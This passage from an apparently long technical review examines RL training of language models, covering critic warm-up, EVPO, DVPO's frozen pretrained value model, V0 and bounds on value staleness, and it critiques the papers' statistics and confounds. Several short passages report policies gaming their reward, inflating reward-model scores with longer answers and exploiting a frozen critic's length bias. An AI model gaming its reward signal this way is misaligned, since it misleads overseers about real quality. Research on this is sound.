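*Knowing When to Ask* comes closest to such a comparison. It measures the critic's calibration error, the average gap between the predicted and actual chance of success, which was 0.043 after a warm-up on a selected mixture of questions, 0.137 after a warm-up on random questions, and 0.238 with no warm-up. The content of pretraining clearly changes what the critic learns. But the nine-point difference in the policy's score is between the selected mixture and no warm-up, so it could reflect what the critic learned, avoidance, or both.

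### Switching between the critic and the average

Setting a fixed period of warm-up or suppression requires knowing in advance when the critic will become useful. EVPO instead chooses the baseline during training, separately for each prompt. It uses the critic's predictions if their explained variance on that prompt's answers is above zero, and the average return otherwise. The critic keeps training in both cases.

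Pan and colleagues tested EVPO on the two games, on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and on competition mathematics (labelled MATH), using a 7-billion-parameter model for the mathematics. They also tested StarPO-S, a PPO variant that filters out groups of attempts whose rewards vary little, and DAPO, a GRPO variant that discards groups in which every answer earns the same reward. The scores are success rates.

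| Task | Before training | PPO | StarPO-S | GRPO | DAPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 0.139 | 0.314 | 0.455 | 0.156 | 0.162 | 0.604 |
| FrozenLake | 0.133 | 0.611 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.207 | 0.684 |
| WebShop | 0.025 | 0.252 | 0.178 | 0.143 | 0.127 | 0.303 |
| MATH | 0.332 | 0.373 | 0.371 | 0.379 | 0.385 | 0.416 |

EVPO has the highest score on every task, and on Sokoban it nearly doubles PPO's score without any value pretraining. That gap is far too large to come from sampling. The lead on MATH is less certain. Each score is the best validation result of a run, from 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, and sampling alone could produce a standard error of about 0.03 in the difference between two methods, which is about the size of EVPO's 0.031 lead over DAPO. The comparison also lacks a PPO run with critic warm-up, so it doesn't show whether switching is better than pretraining.

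On three of the tasks, EVPO often used the average instead of the critic at first and did so less as training went on, as expected if the critic was improving. On FrozenLake, it began using the average more often again around step 80, when the policy stopped making progress. Value pretraining protects only the start of a run, so it would not have helped at that point.

Pan and colleagues also tested thresholds of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and found that zero worked best. With a negative threshold, training was slow at first because the policy relied on an immature critic. With a positive threshold, training went well early and collapsed later. The late collapse makes sense because a positive threshold can exclude good critics. When outcomes are very random, even a perfect critic may explain only 16 per cent of the variance, as in the earlier example with true values of 0.3 and 0.7.

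The agreement with the theory may be partly luck, though, because explained variance is a rough estimate when computed from a small group. A critic whose predictions vary half as much as the returns and are unrelated to them would still pass the test about a quarter of the time with eight answers in a group, and about a sixth of the time with sixteen. Moving the threshold by 0.1 should then change few decisions, so locating the peak precisely would take repeated runs of the sweep.

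*Le Critique* tests a gradual version of the switch, called TETHER. Its baseline is a weighted average of the critic's prediction and the mean return of the other answers to the prompt. All the weight is on the mean at first, and it shifts towards the critic only as far as this improves the prediction of returns. TETHER beat the plain critic on all four tasks. Both critics had 20 steps of pretraining, so a short pretraining phase had not removed the problem.

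On Sudoku, however, TETHER stayed below the group-mean baseline, even though it ended up giving the critic more weight there than on any other task. The paper suggests that relying on a poor critic early in training does damage that compounds, which would explain why the plain critic did so badly. This does not fully explain TETHER's shortfall, because TETHER starts from the group mean. Perhaps the baseline that best predicts returns does not give the least noisy policy updates.

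### Warm-up when the reward comes from preferences

All these experiments use verifiable rewards, and most of the tasks are games, puzzles or agent tasks. Pan and colleagues note that a learned reward model might behave differently. Critic warm-up was used in RLHF before it was used in reasoning, but researchers have seldom tested it in RLHF.

In an early test, reported in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model on requests that tested helpfulness and harmlessness, with a reward model trained on human preferences. They compared a critic that started from the reward model with one that started from the supervised model with a random output layer. They also trained a critic alone until its loss was close to zero before starting PPO.

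The choice of starting model affected early numerical stability, but the runs converged to similar results. Pretraining the critic made optimisation more stable. The paper attributes this to better advantage estimates and recommends critic pretraining in place of the usual gradual increase in the learning rate. The evidence is a set of training curves from runs deliberately stopped before they reached their best results.

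Zheng and colleagues worried most about a different instability, in which the policy in plain PPO learned patterns that the reward model scored too highly. Its answers became longer and its reward rose, but human judges did not find them better. A more accurate critic can't prevent this, because it would correctly predict the inflated scores. A penalty for moving away from the supervised model kept long runs stable.

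Warm-up then became common practice. *Baichuan 2* (2023) trained the critic for 20 steps before the policy, and *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) for 30. *OpenRLHF* (2024), a widely used training framework, lists freezing the policy at the start among its methods for stabilising PPO. None of the three reports a comparison with a run that skipped the warm-up.

*InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes 50 iterations of critic pretraining and compares a critic that started from the reward model with one that started from the supervised model. Its result differs from that of Zheng and colleagues. The critic that started from the reward model had larger errors for the first few iterations, but after about 20 iterations its errors were smaller, and its policy earned higher rewards.

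*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that briefly pretraining the value model improved an image generator's final performance. The test used GenEval as the reward, which is sparser and less smooth than the human preference model used elsewhere in the paper.

Nikulkov ran the clearest later test of warm-up on a preference reward, training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with λ = 1 and a critic that started from an ordinary reward model. Freezing the policy for the first 25 steps, until the critic had become accurate, led to clearly worse results than training both from the beginning. Nikulkov's explanation is that training made only one pass through the dataset, so the policy never learned from the 25,600 prompts used in those steps.

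That is as many samples as Pan and colleagues used for their warm-up on Sokoban, where it helped. The results may differ because the critic would otherwise have stayed bad for about 150 steps on Sokoban, but only 20 to 30 in Nikulkov's runs. When an online critic recovers that quickly and its errors add only noise, a warm-up prevents little damage and may not be worth holding the policy fixed while the critic learns. Pretraining the critic on existing preference data would avoid that delay.

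## Training runs on human-preference data

DVPO trains its value model on preference data before policy training begins. Huang and colleagues compared it with PPO and with methods that need no critic, and their runs are the most direct test so far of a pretrained value model in RLHF. They trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset with feedback generated by GPT-4 instead of human annotators.

### Benchmark scores

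The experiments fall into two groups. The base group starts from Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, not yet trained to follow instructions. In the first version of the paper, Huang and colleagues use 30 per cent of UltraFeedback for supervised fine-tuning, 50 per cent for the reward model or value model, and 20 per cent for reinforcement learning. The instruct group starts from models already trained to follow instructions, such as Mistral 7B and the instruct version of Llama 3 8B. Reinforcement learning uses 10,000 prompts.

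Huang and colleagues test the final policies on three sets of open-ended questions, and a language model judges the answers. MT-Bench gives a score from 1 to 10 on 80 conversations. Arena-Hard (500 prompts) and AlpacaEval (805 prompts) give the percentage of prompts on which the policy's answer beats a reference answer. AlpacaEval also corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The results for the base group follow.

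| Model | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, supervised only | 4.87 | 10.3 | 9.79 |
| 8B, PPO | 4.98 | 11.7 | 11.14 |
| 8B, DVPO | 5.01 | 11.8 | 11.33 |
| 3B, supervised only | 5.22 | 10.4 | 8.19 |
| 3B, PPO | 5.33 | 13.5 | 11.54 |
| 3B, DVPO | 5.73 | 15.1 | 12.33 |

At 8 billion parameters, DVPO leads by 0.1 points on Arena-Hard, which is half a prompt out of 500. If each prompt counts as a win or a loss, the difference between two scores at this level has a standard error of about two points. Reinforcement learning added only about 1.5 points, so it is hard to tell either policy from the supervised model on this benchmark. A policy that changes so little is also a weak test of a frozen value model, because the model's predictions become outdated only as the policy changes.

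The 3B policies improved more, and DVPO's lead over PPO is larger, at 1.6 points on Arena-Hard and 0.4 on MT-Bench. The Arena-Hard lead is still within the sampling error, and the MT-Bench lead is based on 80 conversations. DVPO is ahead of PPO in all six comparisons, but the same policies were tested on all three benchmarks, so there are only two independent comparisons, one per model size. If the two methods were equally good, DVPO would come out ahead in both by chance one time in four.

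DVPO's largest reported lead over PPO on Arena-Hard is in the instruct group, where models trained from Llama 3 8B Instruct scored 39.2 with DVPO, 36.3 with PPO and 34.1 with GRPO. By the same rough calculation, the standard error is about three points, so DVPO leads PPO by about one standard error and GRPO by 1.7. In the first version of the paper, the model scored 20.6 before this training. If the two versions graded it the same way, ordinary PPO achieved most of the improvement that DVPO did.

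The methods in this group also used different reward models. DVPO's value model trained on labels from UltraRM, which has 13 billion parameters, while the baselines used one that Huang and colleagues call "scalarRM". A better reward model could raise the final score by three points without value pretraining, so the difference between 39.2 and 36.3 can't be credited to DVPO's design alone.

The Mistral results in the first version have a similar weakness, because they include no PPO run and the ReMax model was one that its developers had already published, so its training settings did not match DVPO's. ReMax is a critic-free method whose baseline is the score of the answer the policy gives when it always picks its most likely token. On Arena-Hard, DVPO scored 24.7, ReMax 21.9 and DPO 16.3. DVPO also scored highest on AlpacaEval, with 27.43, but there DPO (26.80) outscored ReMax (20.55).

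### Memory and time

The savings in memory and time are easier to accept because they follow from how the method works. Huang and colleagues measured them on eight A100 graphics processors.

| | PPO, 3B | DVPO, 3B | PPO, 8B | DVPO, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per processor (GB) | 41.4 | 27.5 | 79.0 | 60.5 |
| Seconds per step | 23 | 13 | 70 | 48 |

DVPO used 34 per cent less memory and 43 per cent less time per step than PPO for the smaller model, and 23 per cent less memory and 31 per cent less time for the larger one. The results for the two sizes aren't quite comparable, because PPO ran out of memory at 8 billion parameters until Huang and colleagues split the models' weights across the processors.

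These savings come from freezing the value model and dropping the reward model, not from pretraining. A pretrained critic that kept learning would take as much time and memory per step as PPO's critic. Li and colleagues found a similar saving when they froze the critic in their mathematics runs. Each step took 421 seconds instead of 582 (28 per cent less), and peak memory fell by 9.4 GB per processor.

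### Steps to the peak

The evidence on stability is a set of training curves. For the 8B model, Huang and colleagues report that PPO's reward peaked at step 1,250 and DVPO's at about step 800. For the 3B model, the peaks came at steps 600 and 350. They say DVPO took about three quarters as many steps as PPO, but the ratios are 0.64 and 0.58. The three-quarters figure probably dates from the first version of the paper, where DVPO's peak for the 3B model was at step 450, three quarters of 600. The later change to 350 could reflect a new run or a new reading of the curve.

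PPO's 8B peak, at step 1,250, may simply be the end of the run. The first version of the paper gives a batch size of 8. If that is the total, one pass through the 10,000 prompts takes exactly 1,250 steps. If each of the eight processors has its own batch of 8, 1,250 steps is exactly eight passes. Either way, one would expect the run to end there, and PPO's reward may still have been rising. In that case, the comparison is between the step at which DVPO stopped improving and the step at which PPO's run ended.

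Even a real peak is hard to locate, because once a reward curve has levelled off, noise determines which point on the plateau is highest. Li and colleagues ran the same frozen-critic method three times with the same recorded seed settings. The runs reached their best accuracy at steps 220, 30 and 270 on one set of competition problems, and at steps 290, 40 and 30 on another. Accuracy on a few dozen problems is noisier than an average over training batches, so the locations of the DVPO peaks may be more reliable than these. But with one run per method, a gap between two peaks is weak evidence of a difference in speed.

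There is still reason to expect pretraining to speed up training here. In Nikulkov's runs on preference data, a critic that started from a reward model became accurate after 20 to 30 steps, but each step used about 1,000 answers. If Huang and colleagues' PPO run had only 8 answers per step, it produced 10,000 answers in total, fewer than half as many as Nikulkov's critic needed. Its critic may not have become accurate before the run ended, although the number of updates also matters, and small batches allow more updates per answer. DVPO's value model, in contrast, had already trained on half of UltraFeedback. If this explanation is right, pretraining helps most in short runs with small batches, and a longer PPO run might catch up.

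### Whether the curves are smoother

Huang and colleagues write in the abstract of the ICLR version that pretraining a value model "simplifies and stabilizes" RLHF. Their evidence that it reduces oscillation is the appearance of the training curves. They describe DVPO's reward as rising more smoothly than PPO's, but report no repeated runs, error bars or numerical measure of oscillation. A simple measure would be the standard deviation of the reward around its moving average, over several seeds.

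It also matters what the DVPO curve plots, because no reward model scores the policy's answers during DVPO training. The description mentions both reward scores and value scores. The curves are comparable if someone scored the answers separately with the same reward model for both methods. If the DVPO curve shows the frozen model's own predictions, it would look smoother even if the two policies were equally erratic, because a well-calibrated value model's predictions vary less than the returns they predict. If the model explains 20 per cent of the variance in returns, its predictions have 20 per cent of that variance and less than half the standard deviation. A smooth rise in those predictions would show only that the policy was steadily learning to write what the frozen model rates highly.

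### The citation for "converge more stably"

Huang and colleagues credit this finding to a paper by Noukhovitch and colleagues that appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. Huang and colleagues cite the paper once for the statement that a pretrained value model makes the policy converge more stably, and again in an appendix for the statement that such a model makes it converge faster.

Elastic reset, the method in that paper, changes the policy rather than the value model, which the abstract does not mention. The method keeps a moving average of the policy's weights. Periodically, it replaces the policy with that average and resets the average to the initial model. This moves the policy back towards the initial model, and the policy soon regains the lost reward. Noukhovitch and colleagues aim to earn more reward with less drift from the initial model in the same number of steps. They test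 the method on a small translation task, a mock sentiment task with film reviews, and a 7-billion-parameter chatbot that answers technical questions.

The paper's main result therefore can't support either statement. A side observation about starting the critic from the reward model might support them, since *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which Noukhovitch co-authored, cites the same work for that advice. But such a critic keeps learning, whereas DVPO's is frozen, so only Huang and colleagues' own experiments can support the sentence in their paper.

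### Too many changes at once

Those experiments cannot separate the effect of value pretraining from the effects of DVPO's other changes. Unlike PPO, DVPO pretrains the value model, freezes it, does not score the policy's answers, and uses the value model's prediction for each token directly as the advantage. A difference in results could come from any of these changes, or from two that partly cancel. Two further runs would separate their effects.

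| Run | Value model at the start | Keeps learning | What the advantage uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | Reward model, or new output layer | Yes | Reward and predictions |
| Warm-started PPO | DVPO's pretrained model | Yes | Reward and predictions |
| PPO with a frozen critic | DVPO's pretrained model | No | Reward and predictions |
| DVPO | DVPO's pretrained model | No | Predictions only |

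Comparing warm-started PPO with ordinary PPO would test the effect of value pretraining alone. Freezing the critic in the warm-started run would then show how much freezing helps or hurts, and removing the reward would show how much the observed scores depend on it. Huang and colleagues report only the first and last of these runs.

The missing runs don't require a new value model. DVPO's value model predicts the return expected after each token, which is the value of the text up to and including that token. PPO can therefore use the prediction at one token as its baseline for the next. Only the first token of an answer has no earlier prediction, because the value model is trained on answer tokens and not on the prompt.

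The value-pretraining ablation in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* has the right design for the first of these comparisons because it keeps every other hyperparameter the same, but it concerns images. For text, the nearest tests are critic warm-ups, which made optimisation more stable in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* but worsened the final policy in Nikulkov's runs. In both cases, the critic trained on the policy's own answers rather than existing preference data.

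The PPO baseline is poorly defined because Huang and colleagues do not state how they initialised its critic. Experiments on UltraFeedback commonly initialise the critic from the reward model. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) does so with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and *OpenRLHF* recommends it. If the baseline did this and also followed *OpenRLHF*'s advice to freeze the policy at first, it already included a short period of value pretraining, and the experiment mostly compares a critic that keeps learning with one that does not. If the critic instead began with a random output layer, DVPO was compared with a weaker baseline.

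### Shared settings and the KL test

Huang and colleagues gave PPO and DVPO the same hyperparameters, which may suit one method better than the other. The first version of their paper lists a single learning rate for PPO, 2 × 10⁻⁶. If the critic also used this rate, it learned no faster than the policy. The OpenRLHF developers advise a higher rate for the critic, and in the Gemma experiments on reward shaping the critic's rate is about 17 times the policy's. DVPO doesn't need a critic learning rate during policy training because its value model is frozen.

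The experiments also varied the KL coefficient β, but only for DVPO. They can therefore show whether DVPO is sensitive to β, but not whether PPO is more sensitive, which would have to be shown to claim that DVPO is more stable. If the results were used to choose β for the main runs, then β was tuned for DVPO but not for the baselines.

The same β also restrains the two methods unequally, because its effect depends on the size of the penalty relative to the learning signal. DVPO's signal is a prediction at every token, while PPO's is mainly one score at the end. The method under weaker restraint will usually raise its reward sooner and drift further from the supervised model. Plotting reward against KL distance from that model, instead of against training steps, would show this. Noukhovitch and colleagues evaluate methods in much the same way in their work on elastic reset, considering reward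 and drift together.

### The nearest independent test

No independent replication of DVPO on preference data seems to have appeared. The closest experiment is by Li and colleagues, who worked on mathematics and do not cite DVPO. Their PPO arm starts from the same pretrained critic as the frozen-critic arm, but keeps training it and takes its reward from the verifier. The two arms still differ in two ways, but unlike Huang and colleagues' comparison, this one gives PPO the benefit of value pretraining.

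With that benefit, PPO was as stable as the frozen-critic method. Neither arm collapsed in 300 steps. The policy's entropy, which measures how varied its token choices are, fell gradually from 0.32 to 0.25 under PPO and to between 0.21 and 0.22 in the three frozen-critic runs. If removing the "moving target" were the reason training is stable, the PPO arm should have been visibly less stable.

In earlier runs, which made between 2 and 16 policy updates on each batch of answers, both methods failed, with entropy either falling towards zero or rising without settling. With a single update per batch, both trained steadily. The settings in the first version of Huang and colleagues' paper imply about eight updates per batch, from four passes through the batch with two updates each. Some of the roughness in their PPO curves may therefore come from the update schedule. But DVPO had the same schedule,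 so the schedule would explain the difference between the PPO and DVPO curves only if noisier advantages make repeated updates more harmful.

One of Li and colleagues' variants is closer to DVPO because it drops the pass-or-fail cut-off, so the policy could keep increasing its reward by raising the frozen critic's score. Accuracy on the 2026 AIME questions peaked at 29.2 per cent, above PPO's best of 25.0, but every run of this kind later declined as the policy exploited the critic's remaining length bias. DVPO's KL penalty, which these runs lacked, may prevent such a decline or only delay it. Counting steps to the peak would not show whether a decline follows.

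## Measurements of value accuracy as the policy changes

A frozen value model is safe only if its predictions stay accurate as training changes the policy. Predictions for prompts and partial answers can become outdated, as in the earlier example with two openings, but scores for finished answers should become inaccurate only if the policy starts writing unfamiliar text. Most published measurements cover finished answers or prompts alone.

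### DVPO's value model against PPO's critic

Huang and colleagues tested value models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, counting how often the preferred answer received the higher value (guessing would score 50 per cent). They compared DVPO's pretrained model with the critic from the end of a PPO run. The pairs came from a held-out part of UltraFeedback and from HH-RLHF, a collection of human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness whose prompts were new to both models.

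| Pairs from | Llama 3 8B, pretrained | Llama 3 8B, PPO critic | Mistral 7B, pretrained | Mistral 7B, PPO critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 68.1 | 60.6 | 64.5 | 57.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 63.3 | 57.5 | 60.8 | 53.8 |

The pretrained model leads by 5.8 to 7.5 points. Several related scores in an appendix are exact multiples of 0.05, which suggests they were computed on about 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Sampling error in each gap would then be about 1.5 points, too little to explain the lead.

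Huang and colleagues explain the lead by saying that a critic learns to predict returns for the current policy, so it is most accurate on answers that this policy is likely to generate. That is probably right, but it also means the test favours DVPO. Other models generated the UltraFeedback answers, and DVPO's value model was trained on labels for answers of this kind, whereas the critic was trained on the policy's own answers.

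Even a perfect value model could rank answers wrongly in this test. The pretrained model's scores match those the appendix gives for averaging the predictions over all tokens of an answer. Suppose a bad answer has a true value of 0.8 for the first 90 per cent of its tokens, which falls to 0.1 after a mistake. A good answer has a true value of 0.6 for its first half and 0.8 for its second. The averages are 0.73 and 0.70, so exact predictions would rank the bad answer first.

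The test also cannot show whether a frozen value model becomes less accurate as the policy changes. The pairs and the model stay the same, so the score would remain 68.1 however far the policy had moved. The HH-RLHF pairs add new prompts, but not answers from the policy as it changes. Detecting a loss of accuracy would require answers sampled from the policy at several points in training, and Huang and colleagues report no such results.

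### Against an ordinary reward model

RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, also consists of pairs of finished answers. Huang and colleagues used it to compare their value model with an ordinary reward model trained on the same data.

| Category | Llama 3 8B, value model | Llama 3 8B, reward model | Mistral 7B, value model | Mistral 7B, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 88.3 | 95.5 | 75.4 | 93.8 |
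| Chat, hard | 67.5 | 58.5 | 61.4 | 52.4 |
| Safety | 66.8 | 73.9 | 66.7 | 64.1 |
| Reasoning | 79.2 | 65.4 | 64.4 | 60.3 |

The averages are close, at 75.5 and 73.3 for Llama and 67.0 and 67.7 for Mistral. The value model does better on hard chat and reasoning but worse on easy chat, where the gap is 18 points for Mistral. Training on every token therefore seems to preserve most of what a reward model learns about finished answers, although it changes which pairs the model gets right.

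The reward model's own accuracy on the UltraFeedback pairs is missing. If PPO's critic started from that reward model, the difference between their accuracies would show how much ranking ability the critic lost during training. If the critic started with a random output layer, its 60.6 per cent accuracy would instead measure what it had learned from scored answers.

Huang and colleagues also report that accuracy rises with model size, from 63.6 per cent at 3 billion parameters to 68.1 at 8 billion and 70.6 at 13 billion. The models differ in more than size, however. The largest belongs to the older Llama 2 family, and Mistral 7B scores 3.5 points less than Llama 3 8B, which is nearly the same size. The choice of labels made a similar difference. A value model trained on plain +1 and −1 labels scored 67.9, against 64.5 for one trained on a reward model's scores. That gap is half of the Mistral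 model's lead over PPO's critic, though Huang and colleagues call the two approaches virtually identical.

### V0, a value model that reads the policy's record

V0 (Zhang et al., ICML 2026) predicts the policy's success on a new prompt from its record on 256 earlier prompts. A frozen embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, which a small adapter converts into about 1,000 features. TabPFN, a network pretrained to predict missing labels in tables, then predicts the new prompt's label using the 256 earlier prompts as labelled rows.

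Zhang and colleagues trained only the adapter. To collect data, they ran GRPO on mathematics problems with three language models and saved about 247 checkpoints of each. They estimated each checkpoint's true success rate from ten answers per prompt.

Plain training on these data allows a shortcut. A model can predict fairly well from the policy's overall success rate alone, without considering how hard the new prompt is. The training loss therefore includes a ranking term,

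−log σ( s(x⁺) − s(x⁻) )

where s is V0's raw score, and x⁺ and x⁻ are a prompt that the policy solves and one that it fails. Both scores use the same record, so anything that V0 adds for the policy's general ability cancels, and only differences between prompts can reduce this term.

Accuracy is measured by AUC, the probability that a prompt the policy usually solves gets a higher score than one it usually fails. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The baseline is an online value model trained for five passes over the initial policy's answers, then for five more over new data at every step.

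| Policy | V0, prompts may recur | Online model, prompts may recur | V0, new prompts | Online model, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.913 | 0.840 | 0.710 | 0.560 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.904 | 0.898 | 0.689 | 0.512 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.879 | 0.830 | 0.693 | 0.527 |

Both models do much better when test prompts may have appeared in training at earlier steps, so much of their accuracy comes from memorizing which problems are hard. On new prompts, the online model is barely better than guessing. It had a form of value pretraining and kept learning, but so many passes over the same data raise the risk of the overfitting that Yuan and colleagues suspected in long value pretraining. A more carefully trained critic might have done better.

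In a second test, the value models predict which of two checkpoints does better on a prompt where their success rates differ. On new prompts, V0 was right in 80 to 90 per cent of cases, compared with 30 to 51 per cent for the online model. This test bears more directly on staleness, although, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a model that judged only a checkpoint's overall ability could also do well.

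In most of these tests, V0 had trained on data from the same GRPO runs. In a harder test, V0 trained only on early checkpoints and then predicted the results of later ones. Zhang and colleagues describe its AUC as stable there too. This is good evidence that a value model with fixed weights can stay accurate as the policy improves, provided it keeps receiving fresh results.

### Results or sample answers

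DVPO's value model also receives a description of the policy, but this consists of sample questions and answers without scores, whereas V0 receives scores without the answers. V0's AUC on new prompts was only 0.538 with 32 results instead of 256, and 0.733 with 512. DVPO trains its value model on sequences of at most 1,024 tokens, which leaves room for only a few sample answers if they share that limit. One answer may contain more information about a policy than one pass or fail, so the counts are not directly comparable, but Huang and colleagues report no test with the sample answers removed.

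An example in their paper raises further doubt about what the value model's predictions depend on. Of two answers to "As an island, is Beijing located in Asia?", one begins "Beijing is not an island" and the other "Beijing is an island". The text is identical up to "is", yet the prediction at that word is −0.26 in the first answer and −0.62 in the second. Different sample answers could explain this, since the two answers may come from different policies. If the sample answers were the same, or absent, at least one prediction is wrong by 0.18 or more, because the same text under the same policy has only one value.

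Zhang and colleagues argue that the text of a partial answer does not show which policy wrote it. In their example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 4-billion-parameter model begin a problem about complex numbers in the same way, correctly finding that the number must lie on the imaginary axis or on a circle of radius 2. The larger model then finds the shortest distance to the circle geometrically, while the smaller one switches to trigonometry and fails. They put the value of the shared text near 1 for the larger model and near 0 for the smaller, although they do not report repeated attempts from that point. The argument is sound, but these two models differ more than a policy usually changes during RLHF.

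### Why V0 stops at the prompt

V0 cannot take a partial answer as input. Its training examples pair whole prompts with final results and don't show how the chance of success changes after a good or bad step. Zhang and colleagues leave prediction at each token to future work.

As a baseline, V0 gives every token in an answer the same advantage, and its errors only add noise. Zhang and colleagues first used V0 more cautiously, to decide how many answers GRPO should sample for each prompt. This raised the score on the 2024 AIME questions from 41.0 to 50.2. Using success rates from the previous pass through the data instead raised it to 44.6. On MATH-500, an easier set, those success rates did slightly better than V0.

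V0.5 puts the frozen prediction into the baseline but checks it against new answers. With rewards of 1 and −1 and k answers, the check ignores any gap between the prediction and the average score up to 1/√k, because chance could produce it. Beyond that, the weight on the average is

w = D / (D + 1/k), with D = (average − prediction)² − 1/k

With four answers, the check allows a gap of 0.5, or 25 percentage points in the success rate. If V0 predicts 50 per cent and the true rate is 75, the check leaves the frozen prediction unchanged about two times in three. It therefore catches large errors but often misses moderate ones, which is acceptable because errors in the prediction mainly add noise.

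With fixed groups of one or two answers, training failed to converge. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the check rejecting good predictions too often. In groups this small, the baseline also depends heavily on the answer it is used to judge, which probably contributes to the failure. Suppose V0 correctly predicts a 90 per cent success rate, or 0.8 on this scale, and the single answer fails. The weight on the average rises to 0.69, the baseline drops to −0.44, and the advantage is −0.56 instead of −1.8. Successes still get +0.2, so the average advantage is about +0.12 when it should be zero. No run used the frozen prediction alone, so we cannot conclude from the failure that the prediction was too inaccurate.

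### A frozen critic followed through training

Li and colleagues measured the accuracy of a frozen critic more directly in their mathematics runs. At each of several steps, they used it to score 1,024 answers from the policy and calculated the AUC for telling correct answers from wrong ones. In the healthy runs, the AUC changed by between −0.006 and +0.002 per 100 steps, with no significant trend over about 300 steps. The cut-off that best separated correct from wrong answers moved between 0.33 and 0.64, so the critic continued to rank answers about equally well even though the scale of its scores drifted.

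The exception was a run that rewarded the policy with the critic's continuous score. The critic's AUC fell from 0.968 at step 80 to 0.932 at step 250, while the share of answers that finished fell from 36 to 2 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that the critic was by then scoring a kind of text it had never trained on.

These results are more reassuring about a frozen critic's scores for finished answers than about its forecasts for unfinished ones. The critic scored each answer only at its last available token, and the policy improved only slightly, from solving about 52 per cent of training problems to 53 or 54 per cent.

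Li and colleagues also tested the critic's predictions from partial answers, but only for the initial policy. They cut 1,024 answers at fixed lengths and compared each prediction with the final result.

| Tokens so far | AUC, all answers | AUC, answers to the same problem | Share of variation due to the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.958 | 0.526 | 99.6% |
| 1,024 | 0.967 | 0.600 | 98.2% |
| 2,048 | 0.967 | 0.647 | 95.5% |
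| 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.836 | 90.5% |

For roughly the first thousand tokens, this critic mostly estimates how hard the problem is for the policy, much as V0 does. It barely predicts which of several attempts at the same problem will succeed. The difficulty estimates become outdated as the policy improves, but an error that is the same for every answer to a prompt only adds noise. The harmful errors are in the estimated differences between ways of continuing an answer, and early in a long answer this critic estimated those differences poorly even before the policy changed. A method like DVPO, which relies on such differences at every token, would get little useful signal there.

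### Critics that fell behind

Han and colleagues measured how inaccurate a frozen critic became when the policy followed the critic's gradient directly. At update 250, the critic's average output on the training batch was about 3 on the log-odds scale, which corresponds to a 95 per cent chance of success, but the true rate was 78 per cent. By update 1,500, the output had passed 80, which corresponds to near certainty, and none of the answers were correct. Pretraining the critic on more data did not prevent this.

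Accurate ranking did not always prevent the policy from declining. On Sudoku, one of the critics ranked answers about as well as before, but its policy declined from the start.

*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about agents, that a fixed critic becomes less useful as the agent improves because the agent stops making the mistakes the critic learned to diagnose. Its method, ECHO, trains the critic and the agent together. The critic writes several diagnoses of an attempt, the agent revises the attempt, and the critic is rewarded for the improvement, with extra weight when the attempt was already good. The paper reports steadier training and more success on long tasks. However, ECHO's critic gives written feedback instead of predicting returns, so the finding applies to value models only by analogy.

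A value model that is updated during policy training can stay accurate. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) trained a small linear model to predict success on a prompt from the policy's internal activity, updating it at every step. Every 40 steps, they compared its predictions with the average success of eight new answers per prompt, and they found no loss of accuracy as the policy improved. They did not test a frozen copy, so the result does not show how much the updates contributed to its accuracy.

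### Error and distance from the starting policy

How stale a forecast can become depends on how far the policy has moved and how much of the answer remains. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) gives a worst-case bound for final scores between 0 and 1. Suppose that at every point the old and new policies can be made to choose the same next step with a probability of at least 1 − ε, and that L steps remain. The results can differ only if the policies disagree somewhere, so the two values differ by at most

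1 − (1 − ε)^L

When ε is 0.01, the bound is 0.18 with 20 tokens remaining, 0.63 with 100 and 0.99 with 500. A frozen forecast is therefore safe near the end of an answer, but the bound guarantees almost nothing at the start of a long one.

KL divergence, which RLHF already measures, gives the same kind of limit. If D is the divergence between the two policies over the rest of the answer, the values differ by at most √(D/2). This bound is 0.1 when D = 0.02 and 0.5 when D = 0.5. When D is 2 or more, the bound allows any error.

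Real errors may be far smaller than these limits. Nobody seems to have published a plot of a fixed value model's error on partial answers against the policy's KL distance from its starting point, which would settle the question. Making one would not take much compute. Continuing 200 partial answers 50 times each would estimate every true value to within about 0.07, and the 10,000 continuations are about as many answers as Li and colleagues sampled in ten training steps.

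## Stable training without value pretraining

Since 2025, several teams have stabilised critic-based training by means other than value pretraining. Their experiments help show whether training fails without value pretraining and whether pretraining is enough to prevent failure. However, the appendices show that some recipes that look like alternatives also train the critic for a while before the policy starts to change.

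### Learning from observed returns

Open-Reasoner-Zero is still the clearest success without value pretraining. Hu and colleagues set λ to 1 for both the policy and value networks, and found this steadier than a lower λ for both a Llama 3.1 model and Qwen2.5. They used the recipe to train models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, and reward and answer length kept rising at every size. Final scores on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were 31.0, 58.0, 81.4 and 92.2, respectively.

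Large batches probably helped, because each step used 8,192 answers (64 for each of 128 prompts), which averages out much of the noise that an untrained critic adds at λ = 1. The policy was also updated only once per batch, so the probability ratio ρ was still 1 and PPO's clipping had no effect.

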